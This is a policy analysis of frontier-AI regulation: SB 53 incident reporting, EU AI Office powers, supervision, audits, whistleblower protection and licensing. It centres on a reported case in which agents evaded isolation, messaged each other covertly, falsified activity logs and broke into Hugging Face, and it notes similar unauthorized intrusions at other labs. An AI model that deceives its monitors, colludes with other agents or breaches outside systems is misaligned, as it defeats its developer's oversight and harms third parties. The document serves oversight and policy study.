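According to Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack in the summer of 2026 and had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. The company meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

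The nonprofit METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local describes the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers to the test, though METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

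### Why it didn't count as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event counts if it fits any one of them. All four concern frontier models, so the research model would also have to exceed the law's compute threshold.

**Tampering with model weights.** Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has reported any injury from the intrusion, so it does not meet this test even if the agents reached any weights.

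**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three causes in the definition. But the harm was apparently far too small to qualify. The theft or destruction of valuable data could count toward the $1 billion total, since SB 53 includes intangible property, but nothing on the public record suggests losses on that scale.

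**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but the statute covers only loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", which excludes the intrusion.

**Deceiving the developer.** This is the only category that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

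The intrusion comes close to qualifying here because the secret messages and falsified logs look like deception aimed at monitoring. The agents were in an evaluation, but the exception doesn't cover every evaluation. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability, and nothing suggests it was testing whether the agents would deceive it. A court could reasonably decide that the exception doesn't apply.

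The remaining condition is increased catastrophic risk, which means that harm at the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion has to become more likely. Officials could argue that breaking into one company during a test doesn't make a billion-dollar attack materially more likely. The opposite argument seems at least as good, because hundreds of agents coordinated with one another, hid what they were doing and breached an outside company, all of which a much worse attack would involve. Snow's answer is therefore defensible, but the text doesn't require it.

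This uncertainty makes developers less likely to report, because they make the initial decision. A developer's lawyers can point to a phrase with no settled meaning and advise it to wait. The 72-hour deadline in Illinois wouldn't solve this, since that state's act uses the same four categories almost word for word. The act's "reasonable belief" standard helps mainly when a company is unsure what happened, but here the uncertainty is about what the law means.

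### Should the state hear about every hack?

The Office of Emergency Services defended the result by telling Mission Local that the legislature never meant AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident to the state. This defense is partly fair, because AI companies face phishing emails and stolen passwords like any other large business. An office that received a report about each incident would struggle to find the important ones.

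But in an ordinary cybersecurity incident someone attacks an AI company, whereas here the company's own models attacked someone else, without instructions to do so, and worked around its monitoring. A law could require developers to report such attacks without covering phishing emails. There were other such incidents. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

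Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 53, thinks SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits and to require measures against loss of control. Both claims are hard to test because nobody knows how officials would have interpreted a law that never took effect. Under the bill's 72-hour deadline, the state would at least have learned sooner about any incident that qualified.

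European law may have a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property. In the rules for AI systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects, so an intrusion that damages only data wouldn't count. California's law includes intangible property, but its damage threshold is so high that this made no difference here. The European Commission has recognized that the EU definition fits frontier models badly, and its guidelines for frontier developers try to work around the problem for cybersecurity.

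### OpenAI's missing risk ratings

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, compared OpenAI's public documents and alleged that the company had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It committed the company to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The ratings would determine the safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of their system cards included the ratings.

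OpenAI had evaluated the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI had released three models without publishing the promised assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face intrusion had just illustrated.

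OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. OpenAI seems to be arguing that the two documents describe the same work. That might be true for cyber risk, but it is harder to see how it could be true for a category that appears in only one of them. OpenAI could still argue that it had done the assessments and never promised to publish the ratings. But SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of the assessments it does under its framework, along with their results, so this defence would also need some explanation. No court has decided the question.

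### The advantage of promising less

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to [developers] to choose what the rules are". A developer has to address the law's ten subjects but doesn't have to meet any particular standard on them. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the framework describes how the developer "approaches" catastrophic risk.

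Suppose two developers each release a model without checking whether it might escape their control. One had promised to rate every model for that risk, and the other had promised to consider the risk where appropriate. The first has clearly broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The second can say that it considered the matter and decided that an assessment wasn't appropriate. Both exposed the public to the same risk, but the company that made the more specific promise faces more legal trouble, so a competent lawyer would advise it to rewrite its framework to promise less.

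SB 53 lets OpenAI delete its ratings at any time without anyone's approval. The company would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the deletion wouldn't excuse anything it had already failed to do.

Companies still have reasons to keep their frameworks strong. A company that visibly weakens its framework can expect bad press, and customers or insurers may want specific commitments. The fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so legal risk alone may not persuade it to give up a document it finds useful. But reputation already gave companies reasons to make good promises before SB 53, which added a penalty for breaking specific promises and almost none for making vague ones.

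Audits could give companies more reason to make vague promises. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, and deviations from "rate every model from one to three" are much easier to find than deviations from "consider the risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a weakness, but better verification will also encourage vaguer promises unless the law sets a minimum standard for what companies promise.

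A legislature could set that minimum without choosing the safety measures itself. It could require each framework to name the tests the company will run, the results it would consider concerning, and how it would respond to them. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, and could choose badly, but outsiders could tell whether they had kept to them.

### The case for starting with transparency

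AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, develops this argument as an answer to the evidence dilemma, in which governments risk acting either too early or too late. A disclosure law lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own measures, but it also makes them show their evidence, which the government can use to write better rules later.

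The reporting rules add little work, at least for companies that were already doing most of what they require. A large developer that publishes system cards has to add some summaries and send a few documents to the California government. If the disclosures turn out to be useless, the state can drop the requirement without having blocked any products or forced anyone to redesign a model. A mistaken ban or approval rule would do much more harm.

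The Midas Project's complaint is good evidence for this view. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it, so a small nonprofit could compare the framework with three system cards and find what was missing. Before the law, the same comparison would have shown only that a company had broken a voluntary promise. The framework also gave the attorney general specific commitments to enforce.

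SB 53 has done much less to produce evidence about accidents. It didn't require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, the most informative failure of the law's first year. The public learned about the intrusion because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let investigators in, on terms that OpenAI largely set. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

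### Changing the incident rule

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, says OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants it to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a developer's internal controls.

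The proposal would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but it covers little else. OpenAI defines the incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. A model that escaped onto the internet and copied itself to a rented server might not qualify, because it wouldn't have compromised anyone's confidential information. A model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research wouldn't qualify either, because the developer isn't a third party. The definition seems to have been written to fit an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed, so accepting it would place very little burden on the company.

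The Carnegie report, published on November 10, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California still needs to do. It also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and might then improve very quickly. It treats several basic questions about SB 53 as open, including how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Newsom's November announcement of baseline standards for all AI companies also made recommendations and did not amend the law.

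A simpler amendment than OpenAI's could delete "causing death or bodily injury" from California's loss-of-control category and define loss of control to include a model that gets around its developer's restrictions and acts on outside systems without authorization. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but not attacks by human hackers. A separate clause could cover serious attempts to sabotage the developer from within. The state would receive more reports, but from only a few companies, and existing confidentiality rules would protect those reports. Speaking after the summer's incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold also wanted the government to be able to investigate serious ones, since a short report written by the developer may leave out what the developer did wrong.

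## How can a regulator check what a developer says?

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own models and conduct, including test results, logs of what its agents did, and emails in which employees argued about whether to release a model. The Midas Project could see that risk ratings were missing from what OpenAI had published, but it could not find out whether anyone at OpenAI had done the work behind them.

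The evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion was almost as one-sided. Hugging Face had logs from its own servers, but OpenAI had the agents' messages, the transcripts of their reasoning and the models themselves. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI says it has since deactivated and encrypted the main model. An official checking OpenAI's account would have had to start by requesting evidence from OpenAI.

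A government can check a developer's claims by demanding evidence, assigning officials to watch the company continuously, sending in outside auditors, or protecting employees who speak up. The European Union has the broadest powers to demand evidence. The American state laws rely more on employees and, in Illinois, on auditors.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. These developers have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the office could only ask them to cooperate until 2 August 2026. It can now compel them to, although models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

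*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes increasingly severe powers that the office could use step by step if, for example, it suspected that a developer never checks whether its models could escape human control.

1. **Information request.** The office asks for the developer's test records and technical documents. The company risks a fine if it ignores the request or gives a misleading answer.
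2. **Structured dialogue.** Before asking for access to the model, the office can hold formal talks with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. **Evaluation.** If the documents aren't enough, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand the source code as well as ordinary access over the internet. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of experts who advise the office, can also justify an evaluation.
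4. **Binding commitments.** The office can hold another round of talks before it orders anything. If the company offers to start testing for loss of control, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.
5. **Ordered measures.** If the company offers nothing adequate, the Commission can require it to comply with the law or reduce the risk.
6. **Withdrawal.** In the most extreme case, the Commission can make the company restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

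The Commission can enforce all of this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The binding commitments may prove the most useful part, because OpenAI can delete a promise from its SB 53 framework at any time but couldn't delete one that the Commission had made binding.

Most of the big developers try to show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed any of the code.

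The Commission has said that it will trust signatories of the code more and send other companies more information requests. This gives Meta a reason to sign. It is also a slightly awkward way to direct the regulator's limited attention, since OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and agents from both companies later broke into other organizations' computers.

### Why the AI Office prefers to talk first

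The office prefers informal meetings with developers to most of these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". In them, officials assess what a developer is doing and answer its questions about the rules. The office began holding them in 2025, when it had no power to compel anything, and it plans to continue and perhaps intensify them. It may use its formal powers when a dialogue isn't sufficient.

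The Commission says it uses dialogues to support companies' efforts to comply, but there are probably other reasons. An engineer may explain a problem more openly in a meeting than a lawyer would in a written reply that could later become evidence. A meeting is also quicker to arrange than an evaluation, and it doesn't commit the office to anything if its suspicion is wrong.

The office is also short of people. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If the whole safety team monitored only the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, there would be about four people per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose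 models by 2030.

The disadvantage of dialogues is that outsiders can't see whether they work. A company that gives a vague answer loses nothing unless the office is willing to escalate, and the company can guess how willing the office is from the size of its staff. Christoph worries that if early talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office doesn't want a confrontation.

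### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office asked developers of the most powerful models extra questions about how they handle systemic risk.

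In October the office turned to the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

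On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So by 6 December the office had opened no formal proceedings over the break-ins.

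That is slow for AI. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July and released GPT-6 Astra in September, before the October requests became public. But it isn't slow for the EU. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

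OpenAI and Anthropic may also have a good legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's authority may depend on which model it looks at, because the exemption for testing applies before a model goes on the market. OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. If the exemption holds, the Commission may have clearer authority over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the main model.

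### Supervising developers like banks

Bank regulators question banks routinely, even when nothing has gone wrong. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups. Staff like these read frequent internal reports, meet managers regularly and ask how they reached particular decisions. They mostly check whether the bank manages its risks sensibly, and look at the underlying data when an answer doesn't convince them.

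Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should treat frontier developers similarly. Wills uses "supervision" to mean that officials have the power to gather information and a lot of discretion in using it. If officials can ask for anything, they almost automatically have discretion, because somebody has to decide what to ask for.

A supervisor of AI companies could read the logs of a company's internal monitoring systems, question its safety team, and ask it to repeat a surprising test while an official watched. Some OpenAI researchers told METR that the company's models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May 2026. If staff noticed the message boards at the time, a supervisor who met them every month might have heard about it before the attack in July.

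Wills recommends supervision only for industries where it is necessary, because it gives officials real power with limited accountability. Necessity involves three conditions.

- No other kind of regulation can achieve the aim.
- The aim is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve it.

Events since Wills wrote have strengthened the case that the first condition is met. California's legislators had to define reportable incidents in advance, and their definition missed the Hugging Face intrusion. Whether the second condition is met depends on how likely and how bad one thinks an AI catastrophe would be, so people who consider that risk speculative will reasonably reject supervision.

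The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had good access to the bank, and 31 of their warnings about its weaknesses were still open when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. An AI supervisor could fail in the same way. It would also have to judge risks that nobody yet knows how to measure well, whereas bank supervisors can at least measure capital.

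A regulator would find it much harder to recruit enough staff than to pay them. Twenty people for each of the five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would make 100 staff. Even at $500,000 per person, they would cost $50 million a year, which fees on the developers could cover. But the recruits would have to understand frontier models and prefer working for a government to working for the companies they supervise.

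### Discretion and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials start to serve the interests of the industry they oversee. Sometimes the cause is money, because a supervisor who hopes for a job at a bank has a reason not to annoy it. The cause can also be social, because officials who spend years with the same clever and confident people may come to see problems the way those people do. Both problems are worse under supervision than under ordinary regulation, since supervisors have more contact with the company and more freedom to be lenient. Much of their work is also confidential, which makes leniency hard for outsiders to notice.

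Wills lists remedies that bank regulators have used or considered. A regulator can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years and make them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised. It can also examine one subject across all the companies at once, such as how each isolates agents during tests. This last remedy seems especially useful for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had similar failures in 2026, and an official who looked at only one company might have accepted its explanation that its case was unusual.

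Rotation is harder in an industry with five big companies than in one with hundreds, because officials would soon have worked with all of them. The waiting period will also lead some of the best candidates to turn the job down, because a researcher who accepts a government salary and then can't work at any leading developer for three years gives up a lot of money.

Discretion can also make officials too harsh. A supervisor who can ask for any document can delay a release by asking for more of them. A company would find it hard to challenge this in public, partly because it has to keep dealing with the same supervisor.

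### Detailed rules or broad principles

A supervisor needs a standard to hold developers to. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds, principles and rules. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require the developer to test every model for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol.

Rules tell companies what they have to do, and officials can easily check whether they did it. But rules go out of date, and a company can run every required test while ignoring a danger that the tests don't cover. For example, a 2024 rule about testing chatbots for dangerous answers would not have covered 1,200 agents that found a way to message each other. A general principle would cover that, but companies can't be sure in advance what it requires, and enforcing it takes more work.

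Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and moving towards rules as people learn which safety practices work. They also want regulators to closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and governments to build expertise urgently. Their advice rests on assumptions that still seem correct, including that the risks are changing fast and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices.

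Close oversight is essential to this proposal. SB 53 is about as flexible as a law can be, but it doesn't provide supervisors who could tell a company that its approach is inadequate. If a company wrote "we consider loss of control where appropriate" in its framework, a supervisor could ask when it had last been appropriate and what the company did.

### What METR was allowed to see

Outside auditors can supply some of the expertise that governments lack. The best-known example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in July and August 2026. METR had already worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a report about AI agents inside those companies. The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

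OpenAI gave METR much more access than any official got under SB 53. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They talked to nine of its researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. But OpenAI had a great deal of control over what they could investigate.

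OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June through 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software server on 26 June, which METR couldn't check, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These limits are sensible for studying that attack, but they exclude the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

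The end date also made the evidence from inside the window less reliable. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the main message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, so agents could have changed or deleted messages first. METR thinks this is unlikely but couldn't rule it out because it had no transcripts from those days.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. This question is reasonable, since some of the tasks were impossible, but the answer could also shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

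None of the seven covers whether OpenAI had been careful enough. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. A regulator deciding whether to punish OpenAI or let it run the same kind of test again would want to know about those subjects first.

METR could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the main model. OpenAI initially chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, covering the vast majority of the agents on the board. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but it could have refused.

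OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a description of the terms. METR's protection was a statement at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is a clever safeguard because readers can learn whether METR objected to a removal, even if they can't see what was removed.

METR also admits that its investigators knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Any auditor who works by invitation has this problem. METR's findings about the agents still look reliable, partly because several of them embarrass OpenAI, but the investigation provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI itself behaved responsibly.

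The law could give an auditor the rights that METR lacked. An official could choose the dates and the questions, the auditor could search the company's records, and the government could receive the full report before the company removed anything. The Illinois audits will partly do this from 2028, but they will check only compliance with the law and the company's framework, so a serious failure that neither mentions could go unexamined.

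### Verifiers licensed by the state

The government could also license private verifiers to check developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a version of this in which the government authorizes private bodies to write standards and certify developers that meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

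Licensing private verifiers would solve the staffing problem, since they can pay whatever it takes to hire the people they need. They could also update their standards much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The government would have to supervise only a handful of verifiers and could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

Verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. A developer that dislikes a finding can hire another verifier the next year, and a verifier with five customers of equal size would then lose a fifth of its revenue. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government recognized them, but the companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later collapsed.

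*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

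The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, so repeat checks would be less decisive for AI. But a state could cheaply copy the rest of the design by choosing each developer's auditor and paying it from a fee charged to all developers. Illinois's ban on tying an auditor's pay to its results helps, but the developer still hires the auditor and can decline to rehire it.

### What SB 53 does for whistleblowers

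Employees already know much of what officials and auditors are trying to find out. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees, along with one current and one former Google DeepMind employee, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

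SB 53 gives employees part of what they asked for. A frontier developer can't use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it can't retaliate against those who do. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

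The rule on proof is quite favourable to employees. A fired employee has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

But the protection has large gaps. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. The final law excludes contractors and covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a server that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. An engineer who maintained that server might have been the first person to notice something odd, but probably wouldn't qualify for protection.

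The law also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists, although the 2024 letter asked for that protection, or to outside evaluators such as METR. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

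California's general whistleblower law fills some of these gaps by protecting ordinary employees who tell a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. It helps much less with conduct that is dangerous but legal, which includes much of what worries AI researchers. An employee who told the state about an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, which officials don't consider reportable, would need to find some other violation or show a danger large enough to count as catastrophic to be protected.

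### The dismissals at OpenAI

News outlets reported at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the intrusion, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Wang was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) report both sides of the dispute.

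OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct and a "breach of trust", and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the details.

The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they also deny that they leaked concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

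Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information, and companies need rules about who can read an executive's email. But OpenAI has given no specifics, and at least two of the three had been closely involved in an investigation of one of the company's failures. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by letting an independent person see the evidence and publish a conclusion.

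SB 53 might not help Korbak, Balesni and Wang even if their account is entirely true. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, and Wang may too, depending on her duties. But talking to METR isn't a protected report, because METR isn't a government authority or part of OpenAI. The favourable rule on proof would apply only if they had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or an official. Their joint letter came after they had lost their jobs, so it can't have been the reason they lost them.

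The dismissals could also weaken outside audits. METR depended on OpenAI staff to explain how they had assembled the data and what else existed. The next employee in that job will know what happened to Korbak, and may check with a lawyer first and answer only the exact question. The three wrote that current employees were "afraid to speak", and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

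California could reduce this risk by adding the Office of Emergency Services to the list of protected recipients, along with any auditor a developer has invited in. A company could still forbid its staff to hand over trade secrets unrelated to the audit, but it couldn't fire someone for honestly answering the auditor's questions about a danger the audit covers.

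## How would a licence for frontier AI work?

A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release a frontier model in California, Illinois or the European Union. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but by then people are already using it. A licence would require the company to get approval before release. Many proposals that people call licensing would not, because the company could still release its model if the government did nothing.

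### Registration, notification, testing and licensing

Registration puts a model on an official list. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a version that Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model is, what data it was trained on, what tests the company ran and what the company knows about the risks. The model wouldn't have to pass a test to be registered. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. Officials could therefore stop most commercial use of a model quickly by suspending its registration. New York and Illinois will also require registration, but of companies rather than individual models.

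Notification means announcing a training run or a release in advance. American companies already notify the antitrust agencies before large mergers. They usually wait 30 days and can then close the deal unless an agency persuades a court to stop it.

Under a true licence, a developer has to convince an official that its model meets a standard, and the official can refuse approval or withdraw it later. Mandatory testing requires the developer to hand its model to official testers before release, but the model doesn't necessarily have to pass.

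| | If officials do nothing | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer can release the model once it has registered | The government needs a reason to suspend the registration |
| Notification | The developer can go ahead when the waiting period ends | The government has to show why the plan should stop |
| Mandatory testing | It depends on what the law says about late tests | The testers have to find any danger, and nobody has to prove safety |
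| Licence | The developer can't go ahead | The developer has to prove that the model meets the standard |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers spend a month on a model and can't tell whether it would try to escape its developer's control. Under notification the company can release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, but a licence would require the company to show that it is safe before releasing it.

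### How drugs, aircraft and reactors win approval

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, draws on the regulation of drugs and aircraft. A drug company first studies a compound's dosing and toxicity, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. It usually runs three phases of trials, which together can take up to a decade. FDA experts then spend six to ten months deciding whether the results show that the drug is safe and works.

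For a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first settle a list of requirements called a certification basis. The requirements are very specific. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. The manufacturer then has to show, mostly through ground and flight tests, that the aircraft meets every requirement.

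Traditionally, the owner of a nuclear reactor needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and later an operating licence before loading any fuel. A newer procedure combines the two permissions, but the commission still has to confirm that the finished plant meets agreed criteria before fuel is loaded.

All three systems rely on a defined product, agreed tests and a design that stays the same for a while. Frontier AI meets each of these conditions poorly.

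A licence would have to cover a model together with its tools and safeguards, and define which changes need a new approval. Unlike a pill, which contains the same molecule wherever it is used, a model can answer questions in a chat window or run as 1,200 agents with access to a company's servers, and its developer can retrain it a week after approval.

Tests are a bigger problem. The FAA can require a space launch to have an expected casualty count of no more than 0.0001, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. Engineers can calculate this figure from the rocket's path and the number of people underneath it. There is no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will sabotage its developer.

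*Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that each developer would release a new generation of models every one or two years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6, so a review of GPT-5.6 that took as long as the FDA's would have finished after the model was out of date.

Two other features carry over well. There are few developers, so a regulator would receive few applications. Developers need approval repeatedly, so a company that cheats on one application risks slower and stricter treatment of the next. That is expensive in an industry where last year's model is worth much less than this year's.

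### A worked scheme

*Certified Safe* adapts the aircraft process for a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

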